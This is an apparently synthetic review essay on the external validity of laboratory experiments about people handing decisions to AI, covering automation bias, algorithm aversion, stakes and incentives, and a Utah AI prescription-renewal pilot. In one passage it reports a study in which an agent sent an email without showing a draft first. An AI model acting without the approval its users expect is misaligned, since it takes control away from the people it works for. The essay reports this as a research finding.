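# External validity of laboratory handover experiments for high-stakes AI deployment

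## Handover experiments and external validity

A handover experiment is a controlled study that measures when, or how often, people let an AI system decide or act in their place. In a common version, a student earns a few dollars for answering questions on a screen and chooses, before the next question, whether to answer it herself or leave it to the AI. Hospitals, airlines and software firms make a choice of the same form when they decide whether an AI system may renew a prescription, adjust a flight plan or change live code without anyone's approval. A wrong choice costs the student perhaps a dollar, but an organisation's choice may stand for years, and much of the harm from a mistake falls on patients, passengers or customers. The question of external validity is whether we can infer anything about the organisation's choice from the student's.

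### Single cases and standing permissions

A handover is a person's decision to let an AI system decide or act in their place. It can cover one case, as when a student leaves one question to the AI, or it can be a standing permission that covers every case of some type until somebody withdraws it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used both forms. Its laboratory participants forecast how well business-school students had done, and each chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine the bonus for all ten forecasts. In two online versions with a different forecasting task, the choice applied to a single forecast.

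A standing permission can cover much more outside the laboratory. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment plans.

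The permission widens in steps. For the first 250 patients, physicians check renewals before they are sent to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 they check them afterwards, according to the pharmacy-benefits firm Healthesystems. Fortune (2026) instead reported the first threshold as 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would mean much more checking. In July, Perrone (2026) wrote in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors reviewed every order during the initial phase and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

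Letting a system act without review also differs from accepting its suggestion after reading it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded both decisions in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. Teams could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering on its own for the rest of the game, but they could still read its suggestions on other questions. A team might well distrust the AI's judgement about when to answer but value its knowledge. The share of suggestions people accept is therefore a poor guide to how often they would let a system act without review.

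Much of the research measures whether people accept AI advice, not whether they hand over decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that the usual measures assume a person who receives advice and keeps the final decision. In practice, accepting advice and handing over a decision can be hard to distinguish. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) counts it as delegation when someone adopts an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little independent checking. That definition seems sensible, since a doctor who signs renewals without reading them has effectively handed them over.

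### Automation bias, complacency and aversion

Automation bias means following an automated system's advice, or its silence, instead of checking other available information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition most researchers use, which comes from aviation psychology and describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead to an omission error, which is a failure to act on a problem because the system did not flag it, or a commission error, which is an action taken on the system's wrong advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave medical students simulated cases in which both could happen. Students made an omission error if they prescribed a dangerous drug because no alert appeared, and a commission error if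 they withheld a safe drug because of a false alert.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has been working well. A pharmacist has become complacent if she reads the first hundred AI prescription renewals line by line, finds nothing wrong and only glances at the thousandth, even if the thousandth is correct. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention.

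People also err in the opposite direction, through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's output even though it is more accurate than the alternative. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the statistical model beat the human forecasters in every study, yet participants who had watched it perform and make mistakes were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In most of the studies, this held even for participants who had watched the model outperform the human. Aversion differs from override, which is any decision to go against the system's recommendation and is the right response when that recommendation is wrong.

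People's attitude to machines depends on the task, so neither tendency holds in general. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, as in fraud detection. They resisted it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

### Internal and external validity

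Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that the thing the experimenters changed caused the difference they found. Experimenters secure it mainly through random assignment. If a randomly chosen half of the participants watch an AI make mistakes and then hand over less often than the other half, the mistakes are the likely cause. External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for other people, settings, systems and outcomes. An experiment with high internal validity can have low external validity.

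Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, trace the distinction between internal and external validity to a 1957 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell, and divide external validity into generalising and transporting. Generalising extends a result from a sample to the population it came from, for example from 300 online workers to online workers at large. Transporting extends the result to a different population, such as hospital pharmacists, and is usually harder, although formal methods exist for it. Most attempts to learn about deployment from a handover experiment involve transporting. Social scientists seldom address either step explicitly. Of more than 1,000 journal articles that Findley and colleagues coded, about 65% touched on external validity, but very few gave it a dedicated discussion.

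Outcomes deserve more attention in delegation research. *The social consequences of AI delegation* reports that most studies examine intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe what people do when a decision matters. What people report can differ greatly from what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, some after talking it over with a language model and others after talking with a person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what people did with the money. A questionnaire alone would have given the false impression that the AI influenced their choices.

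### Direction, size and absolute rate

A result can carry over in part, such as the direction of an effect, its size, or the absolute rate of handover. The direction is whether some change makes people hand over more or less, and the size is how much more or less. The absolute rate is the share of cases in which people hand over at all. The following invented numbers show how one experiment, on the effect of seeing the AI make errors, might turn out in a laboratory and in a hospital.

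| | Laboratory | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cases handed over, no errors seen | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Cases handed over, errors seen | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Change in percentage points | −20 | −5 |
| Odds of handover afterwards, divided by odds before | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Errors reduce handover in both the laboratory and the hospital, but the handover rates differ. Someone relying on the laboratory figure would expect staff who had seen errors to keep 60 cases in 100 for themselves, but they keep 10. Suppose the hospital handles 1,000 cases a week, the AI is wrong in 10 of them, and staff cannot tell which. About four wrong decisions a week would go through without human review at the laboratory rate, compared with about nine at the hospital's rate.

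The effect in the hospital is a quarter of the effect in the laboratory when measured in percentage points, but the two are similar when measured as a proportional change in the odds of handover. These odds, meaning the number of cases handed over for each case kept, fall from 1.5 to 0.67 in the laboratory and from 19 to 9 in the hospital, a drop of slightly more than half in both settings. An effect cannot be the same on both scales when the starting rates differ this much.

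Random assignment protects the comparison between groups, and therefore the direction and size of the effect within the study. It does not protect the absolute rate of handover, which also depends on conditions the groups share, such as the pay, the dullness of the task and the wording of the button. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid three groups under different rules, participants tended to avoid the model under all three, but those with the easiest accuracy target chose it least, apparently because the easy target raised their confidence in their own forecasts. Everyone in that study had watched the model perform, so there was no comparison group for measuring how far the payment rule altered the effect of watching.

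Which of these quantities matters depends on the decision. A designer choosing between two warning screens may need only the direction, but a hospital deciding how many pharmacists to keep for checking needs the rate.

### The four gaps

Laboratory handover experiments differ from deployment in stakes, duration, participants and organisational pressure. Each of these four gaps can push handover up or down, so the experiments may overstate or understate people's trust in AI.

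Laboratory stakes are usually small. In Dietvorst and colleagues' main experiment, betting on the human forecasts instead of the model would have cost the average participant 40 cents. Higher stakes may make people keep a decision rather than hand it over. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to act on it, had no clear preference as bystanders, and cared less whether advice came from a human or an AI when the decision had little personal relevance. But high stakes also make people more afraid of their own mistakes. A doctor who believes an AI system is more accurate has a stronger reason to use it when a patient's life depends on the answer, and may also welcome sharing responsibility for that answer.

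Sessions are also short. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an online study of how people work with a language model, paid 180 participants £3 for a median of 17 minutes. Participants in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) could delegate choices between lotteries to an AI agent and took 27 minutes on average. Complacency can develop over months of use. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. People who use a system for months also have more chances to see it fail, and the experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that they may then abandon it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have done little work on how reliance develops over time.

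In 20 of the 22 studies in that review, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who need tasks that anyone can do. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) list some of the tasks researchers have used, including choosing medicines for aliens and counting jellybeans in a picture. They warn that results from artificial tasks may not generalise to real applications. One might expect professionals to hand over less because they know more. One strong human team in the trivia tournament muted its AI teammates so readily that it lost points. But expertise can also increase handover when it lets people recognise that a system is good, and experts can still rely on a system too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices.

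Participants in laboratory experiments face almost no organisational pressure, since they have no queue of patients and no manager with a target. Targets and thin staffing increase handover, because checking takes time and organisations often buy the system to save time. Other parts of an organisation or profession discourage handover through liability rules, sign-off requirements and opposition. In Utah, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked in March 2026 for the prescription programme to stop, Perrone reported. Pressure can also move the decision to someone else. Once a hospital has granted a standing permission, the pharmacist on duty may have no handover decision to make.

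A hospital differs from a laboratory in all four ways at once, and there is little reason to expect the upward effect of one difference to cancel the downward effect of another.

### How often the system fails, and whether anyone finds out

Two further differences recur throughout the evidence. One is the failure base rate, which is how often the system is wrong in the cases a person sees. Experimenters need errors to study how people respond to them, so many use an enriched test set, in which the rare event has been made common. In the study by Lyell and colleagues, the alert system was wrong in three of the six cases in which students had it switched on, although they had heard that it was highly accurate. Seven of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI, which lets experimenters set the error rate directly.

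A system that failed half the time would not stay in use for long. If a deployed system is wrong once in 200 cases, a person who handles 20 cases has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors (0.995^20 ≈ 0.90). In an enriched set with half the answers wrong, the same person would see about ten. Frequent errors may keep participants alert, in which case laboratory results would understate complacency. They also create more opportunities for omission and commission errors, so the number of mistakes per hundred cases may be far higher than in any hospital.

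The other difference is whether people learn that the system was wrong. Some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model's forecast and the true result side by side 15 times before they chose. The medical students were not told about the system's errors until a debriefing after the last case. Deployments vary in the same way. When software crashes on release, its developers learn of the fault within minutes, whereas an employer rarely discovers that an applicant rejected by a screening system would have done the job well. Where errors stay hidden, they cannot cause the loss of confidence seen in the aversion experiments.

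In Utah, much of this feedback comes from the reviews. During the first phase, the company must send the state a monthly report comparing the system's renewals with the physicians' decisions, according to Healthesystems. After that phase, the system processes renewals independently and only a tenth are due for a check, according to Fortune, so a wrong renewal is much more likely to be discovered through the patient.

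## How laboratory experiments on delegation to AI are built

Researchers use four main designs to study handover. The first describes a task and asks people how much of it an AI should do. The second shows people an AI's advice and tests whether they change their answer. The third lets people choose between doing a task themselves and leaving it to the AI, and the fourth has them work with an agent that can send, write and run things. Researchers often call the results "delegation" or "reliance" whichever design they used, although the designs measure different things.

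| Design | What participants do | What researchers record as handover |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of hypothetical tasks | Read about a task and rate how much of it an AI should do | The stated preference |
| Judge-advisor | Answer, see the AI's advice, answer again | How far the second answer moves towards the advice |
| Binary delegation | Do the task or let the AI do it | The share of cases left to the AI |
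| Live agent task | Instruct an agent that can act by itself | Permissions and interruptions, or ratings afterwards |

### Surveys of hypothetical tasks

Surveys are cheap, and they can cover tasks that would be hard to stage safely, such as comforting someone in distress. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had some experience of AI and were paid $10 each. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios in nine areas of life, and each respondent rated one from each area. Respondents had to assume that an AI could do the whole task, then say how much of it they would want the AI to do, from "None" to "The entire amount".

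Respondents chose "The entire amount" (complete automation) in 15% of the ratings and "None" in 16%. They chose complete automation in 25% of ratings for communication tasks and 10% for mental health and emotional support, where they chose "None" in 32%. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. Privacy concerns did not predict their answers once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors.

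The wording removes much of the doubt of a real decision, because respondents could take the AI's competence for granted, while a hospital manager has to judge whether the system can do the job. Wheeler and colleagues also warn that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits.

A rating of "A lot" for appointment scheduling also leaves open whether the AI may confirm an appointment without asking. Respondents who wanted some automation could describe in their own words how the AI should work. They described an AI acting for them in 48% of the usable answers, and explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override its actions in only 9%.

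### The judge-advisor design

In the judge-advisor design, a participant gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Suppose she estimates that 40 patients will miss their appointments next week, the AI's estimate is 60, and she changes hers to 50. Researchers divide the distance she moved by the distance between her first answer and the advice, which gives (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A score of 0 means she kept her first answer, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. With multiple-choice questions, researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it.

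The first answer shows what the person would have done alone, so researchers can see what the advice changed. But people at work often see the AI's answer before forming their own, and committing to an answer first may make participants more independent. Even a score of 1 shows only that the participant accepted advice, since they saw the answer and could have refused it.

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, began in the same way but replaced the second answer with a question about future use. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students at the Politecnico di Milano, were unpaid, and sessions lasted about 15 minutes. Each participant watched seven videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then inspected an answer presented as the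 AI's. For some participants, this was the output of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Finally, they rated their trust and chose what they would do with a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully.

Participants chose to check in 59% of the 392 trials, to reject the AI in 29% and to delegate fully in 12%. When someone's trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. Yet participants still chose to check or reject in 79% of the trials with high trust, so trust scores are a poor substitute for measuring handover. These figures probably overstate how much checking people would do, because participants only had to say they would check and didn't have to spend time doing it.

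### Binary delegation

In binary delegation, people hand a case to the AI before they know what it will do with it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used this design in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* to study how experience with an AI on one task affects its use on another. They recruited 240 American adults through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and paid them £2.25 each plus a bonus of up to £3. Each person answered ten questions in each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures.

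On every question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer, their own if they had given one, and the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The experimenters had scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trip questions and 90% of the picture questions.

People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. They revised their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, requires. Suppose someone believes the AI is 70% accurate, as firmly as if she had already seen nine of its answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 63%, but a revision half as large would leave it at about 66%.

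Participants also carried beliefs from task to task. Someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, since a rational person would start afresh on each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, because a system that does well on one task may well be better than average on others. Still, the result suggests that an employee who finds an assistant good at drafting emails may expect too much of it when it checks contracts.

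The AI's scripted accuracy is a larger obstacle to applying these results. The grammar questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been more accurate than the AI. And since the AI was always worst at grammar and best at pictures, the effect of its accuracy is hard to separate from the effect of the task.

Biswas and colleagues argue that binary choices are common in real software, citing GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant whose suggestions a programmer can accept or ignore. But the programmer sees a suggestion before accepting it, whereas the participants committed before seeing one, so Copilot is closer to the judge-advisor design. Binary delegation more closely resembles a standing permission, which lets the system act before anyone has seen its output.

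*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) applied the design to a decision with no right answer. Across two online studies, 5,639 participants could choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect participants' pay. Instead of choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. Those who delegated never learned which charity received the money.

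In the first study, with 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was a person. In the second study, which sampled the German and American public, the corresponding rates were 28% and 18%. The second study also included a hypothetical version of the choice.

| Share who delegated in the second study | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
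| To an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| To another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |

With real donations, the AI's lead over the human delegate was 14 percentage points, compared with 5 in the hypothetical version. The hypothetical answers therefore showed the right direction but less than half of the gap. The comparison is not entirely clean, because people who kept the real decision had to make it within 20 seconds, while nobody in the hypothetical version had to choose a charity. But this was true for both kinds of delegate, so it does not easily explain why one rate rose and the other fell.

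Hüholt and Szech think people convince themselves that the AI is more capable so they can pass responsibility to it without feeling guilty. In support, they report that participants who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was not (2.63).

### Live agent tasks

With a live agent, people can react to what the system does as well as what it says. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) paid 20 computer science undergraduates $20 each for a session of about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students used it for five tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, writing and sending an email to a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule, and checking which version of an assignment to submit. The documents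 were invented, and the email went out from a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent on seven scales, each from 1 to 5.

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft. Average trust was 3.10 for that task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. The wish to be asked before the agent acted was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Most students thought the email was adequate, but all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret.

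The researchers suggest that people object more to irreversible actions that others can see than to high stakes. They cite the students' relaxed attitude to the submission check, which had the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only identified a file, and the student would still have had to submit it. The comparison may therefore show only that people mind an agent acting more than advising. The researchers accept that they cannot separate these explanations, and every student did the tasks in the same order.

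The students had to use the agent for every task, so the study did not test whether they would choose to hand tasks over. In the trivia tournament, teams could mute the AI, which gave the researchers a record of when permission was withdrawn. The students' reaction still suggests a weakness in surveys. After the email, 18 of the 20 said they had wanted a preview, whereas few of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents asked for one. The questions and the people differed, but perhaps many people do not think to ask for approval rights until an agent has acted without their approval.

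Chiatti and colleagues propose recording handover while people work, instead of asking about it afterwards. Software would log how much of the task a person gives to the AI, what she checks or revises, and whether she notices problems and takes the work back. They call this record an enacted delegation trace. Suppose one analyst has the AI draft a whole report, finds a wrong figure and rewrites that section, while another has it write a single paragraph and pastes it in unread. The first has handed over more work but supervised it better, a difference that a count of delegated tasks would not show.

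Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built the system, and in their planned first study, students will answer questions about recorded lessons. Logs can record that someone opened a document, but not how carefully she read it.

### Predicting the result in a new setting

Pooling many experiments might give a better forecast than relying on one. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis that MIT's article described, combines 442 comparisons between AI and humans, with 82,078 participants. Under its Capability–Personalization Framework, people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and think the task doesn't need personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for diagnosing skin cancer because they feel that the decision requires an understanding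 of their own circumstances.

On average, the results fit the framework. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. If one group rated an AI and another rated a human, a random member of the first group would give a higher rating than a random member of the second about 58% of the time. Where either condition failed, people preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

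The averages conceal large differences between studies. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives these figures after the removal of eight outliers, with positive numbers meaning a preference for AI:

| AI seen as more capable | Personal treatment seen as necessary | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
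| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.54 to −0.32 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.47 to −0.25 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −0.64 to −0.31 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Someone planning a deployment needs a prediction interval, which gives a likely range for the effect in a new setting, rather than a confidence interval, which concerns the average across settings. In the top row, the average is clearly positive, but the effect in a new setting of the same type should fall between −0.14 and 0.67 about four times in five. If effects follow a normal distribution, people would prefer the human in about one such setting in five. A 95% prediction interval would be about 50% wider. Only the second row's prediction interval excludes zero, and even that one includes zero when the researchers divide the studies into the four groups at the median.

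So a manager who knows that her staff consider an AI capable and the task impersonal can reasonably guess, but not be sure, that they will favour it. She can tell even less about how often they will hand over decisions, because the meta-analysis compares AI with another human. A person may prefer an AI to a colleague and still keep the decision, as most of Hüholt and Szech's participants did.

The prediction intervals also assume that the new setting resembles the old ones. The newest article in the meta-analysis dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from two decades of consumer research and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which shrank almost to zero in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller under more realistic conditions. Laboratory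 experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people care whether a machine or a person does the work.

### Simulated AI and deception

About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI, which lets experimenters give every participant the same answers. But experimenters then have to decide where to put the errors. Biswas and colleagues placed them at random within each task. Real systems often fail in patterns, for example on blurred scans or unusual patients, and experienced staff may learn to keep those cases for themselves. Participants who face random errors have no pattern to learn, so the experiment cannot show whether they would hand over selectively.

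Simulation also often involves deception. Of the 56 participants in Chiatti and colleagues' study, 27 saw correct answers from a dataset and believed they came from an AI. Another 13 saw AI answers into which the researchers had inserted mistakes. The remaining 16 saw the model's unaltered output.

Psychologists commonly allow deception if an ethics board approves it and participants are told the truth afterwards. Deception can make a comparison much cleaner. For example, a researcher testing whether people treat an answer differently when it comes from an AI can give everyone the same answer and vary only the label, but one of the labels will usually be false. Experimental economists generally forbid deception because participants who come to expect lies may doubt that a bonus or donation is real, which also harms other researchers who recruit from the same pool. The Karlsruhe Institute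 of Technology, where Hüholt and Szech ran their experiments, assures participants that everything it tells them in such studies is true.

A truthful description of an AI can still mislead participants. Hüholt and Szech used a real neural network but told participants only that it was "an artificial intelligence". In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to it explained that it would make a better decision, a reason only 4% gave for delegating to a person. The researchers had trained the network to imitate participants who made the choice themselves, so there was little reason to expect it to choose better than they did.

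### What the designs hold fixed

Most laboratory experiments on delegation to AI use tasks with a known right answer and an AI that is often wrong, and participants work alone in a single session. The right answer lets researchers judge whether a handover was a mistake. Hüholt and Szech's experiment had no known right answer, so it could measure how often people delegated but not whether they should have. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants saw 12 wrong answers in 30 questions in one sitting. This can show how trust changes from question to question, but not what happens once using the system has become routine. Participants who work alone also can't ask a colleague for a second opinion.

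Biswas and colleagues reply that researchers need simple, controlled designs to identify a mechanism before they study it in richer settings. This is a good defence. Hüholt and Szech assigned people an AI or a human delegate at random and described the two in almost the same words, so they could attribute the difference in delegation to whether the delegate was an AI or a person. In a hospital, an AI and a colleague also differ in speed, cost and who takes the blame, so it would be much harder to tell which difference mattered.

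However, isolating a cause under one set of conditions does not show how strong its effect is under others. In Hüholt and Szech's second study, the AI's advantage almost tripled when the donation was real rather than hypothetical. Researchers have to vary the conditions to find out which ones matter. Chiatti and colleagues plan to vary time pressure, the AI's apparent competence and the stakes. Stakes are perhaps the easiest to vary, since an experimenter can change what participants stand to gain or lose.

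## Experiments that vary the stakes

A pharmacist who lets an AI system renew a heart patient's prescription risks the patient's health and perhaps her own job. Experimenters can imitate such a decision by describing a scenario where mistakes have serious consequences, by fining participants for mistakes, or by letting a participant's choice affect someone else. Researchers call all three "stakes", but raising one may leave the others unchanged. For example, a participant may read that a company could collapse while she risks only ten cents of her own money.

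### How much money is at stake

Most laboratory payments are very small. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with AI assistance. Base pay, a fixed fee for taking part, appears in 83 of the papers, a bonus in 52, and both in 47. Base pay therefore appears alone in 36 papers and a bonus alone in five. Kaur and colleagues report 41 papers with base pay alone, apparently because they included the five that mention only a bonus.

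On either count, 45 of the 97 papers mention no bonus, though some of the experiments may have included one. A participant who receives only a flat fee earns the same whether she checks the AI's answers carefully or clicks through them.

The bonuses that Kaur and colleagues quote are mostly modest. One study paid 5 cents for each correctly labelled review. Another paid 5 cents for a right prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. A third, more generous study paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. Researchers often say they add bonuses to make an experiment more realistic, but only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how incentives may have affected the results. One team varied the size of the bonus and found no effect on people's trust in a model, but warned that it had tried only a limited range.

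### Stories about grave consequences

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business. Each student chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should provide a service to customers. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the expert 60%, and the student received €4 if the service succeeded. A draw from a pack of cards settled the outcome, so students could see that the odds were genuine. Only the service varied between students, with some reading about driving, MRI scans or criminal case files and others about matchmaking, recipes or weather forecasts.

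The researchers expected students to choose the algorithm more often when someone's life or liberty was involved, because people think harder about important decisions. But only 51% chose it in the three serious stories, compared with 71% in the three trivial ones. Students who chose the human expert gave up an average of 40 cents each.

The researchers acknowledge that these stories differ in more than gravity. Someone who uses a weather app every day and has never sat in a driverless car may doubt that both algorithms succeed equally often, even when told so. The division into serious and trivial is also rough, since students rated choosing recipes at 7.9 out of 10 for gravity, not far below criminal case files at 8.7.

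A second experiment avoided this problem by using a single scenario. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, told 150 students that a company could base a complex decision on advice from a management consultant who was right 60% of the time or a computer program that was right 70% of the time. Half read that the decision hardly mattered, and half read that failure could threaten the company's existence. In the low-stakes group, 13 of 75 students (17%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (31%) in the high-stakes group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 27 percentage points.

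Among the 99 business students, the share choosing the consultant rose from 12% to 36%, which Filiz and colleagues suggest may reflect the students' familiarity with such decisions. Subtracting these students from the totals shows that the share among the other 51 fell, from 30% (7 of 23) to 21% (6 of 28). The effect therefore came entirely from the business students. Perhaps the gravity of a decision matters only to people who can picture the consequences, but with groups this small the difference could also be chance.

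Like the meta-analysis of AI aversion, both experiments compared an algorithm with another human, so they cannot show whether serious consequences make people keep decisions for themselves. Choosing the consultant also cost participants only 10 cents on average, because a right decision earned €1 in both versions of the story, even when the company's survival was supposedly in question. A real manager would give up far more by choosing the less accurate adviser, though she might also value having a consultant to question or blame.

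Filiz and colleagues argue that paying the two groups different amounts would make no sense, because each student saw only one version and could not compare them. This seems wrong, because a student offered €100 for a right answer would not need to see a €1 version to realise that more was at stake.

### Money that participants can lose

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tried to create pressure with money alone. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker judged 16 reviews, first alone and then after seeing the verdict of a simple text classifier, much weaker than today's language models. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on about half of them.

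One group received fixed pay, and the other could lose part of a bonus. Each error cost $0.80 out of a possible $2 in a high-stakes set of eight reviews, and $0.10 out of a possible $1 in a low-stakes set. The analysis covered 85 workers.

On the high-stakes reviews, workers offered the bonus were slightly more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to correct advice after first answering wrongly. The two groups resisted wrong advice about equally well. On the low-stakes reviews, the bonus group resisted wrong advice slightly less well. The statistically significant effects were about 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no difference between two groups and 1 means that everybody in one outscores everybody in the other. A study of 85 people could not normally detect an effect that small, so the test probably treated each worker's many decisions as independent, which exaggerates the certainty.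 Accuracy was no better than chance, at 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus.

The difference in stakes was also smaller than it looks. Three errors wiped out the high-stakes bonus, and someone guessing on eight reviews would make at least three errors about 86% of the time. For someone guessing, getting one more review right was worth about 12 cents on average in the high-stakes set and 10 cents in the low-stakes set. Workers who overestimated their own accuracy would have seen a larger difference, so the payment may have affected mainly these workers.

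Johnson (2025), in another paper called *Raising the Stakes*, varied the bonus and the scenario together. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of invented creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. In the low-stakes version, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. In the high-stakes version, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50 and the accuracy target was stricter.

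High-stakes participants took longer over each diagnosis when they had AI advice, but were no more accurate, and they followed wrong advice more often. Someone who followed the AI on every picture would score 70%, which would earn about £1 of the low-stakes bonus but nothing in the high-stakes version. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure, partly to share responsibility. However, participants may not have felt much more pressure, because the median rating for the importance of the diagnosis was 5 out of 5 in both groups.

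Even stakes of 10 cents can change how often people consult an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could answer or decline each of six questions about obscure visual details in films. The AI's advice was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

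In the experiment that reminded participants of the payment before every question, paying them reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. The share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%, well below the 27% that paid participants achieved without AI. Payment also made people more willing to admit ignorance. With AI available, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, but paid participants without AI declined 41%, so the presence of the AI had a far larger effect than the money.

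Because the advice was so bad, asking for less of it nearly always helped, so the experiments cannot show whether payment made people more discerning or just more reluctant to use AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) included cases where the AI was better than people and cases where it was worse. A fixed bonus scheme lowered reliance on the AI's advice from 0.505 to 0.130, and one with bonuses on only some cases lowered it to 0.199. Reliance fell as intended where people were better, but it also fell where the AI was better.

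Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, found that both pay for individual performance and tournament competition made people work longer and rely more on advice from an algorithm. Almost 1,500 participants estimated prices, with or without the advice, under one of these incentives or for fixed pay. Describing the algorithm as incorporating human expertise also increased use of the advice, especially among people on fixed pay, who otherwise had less reason to use it.

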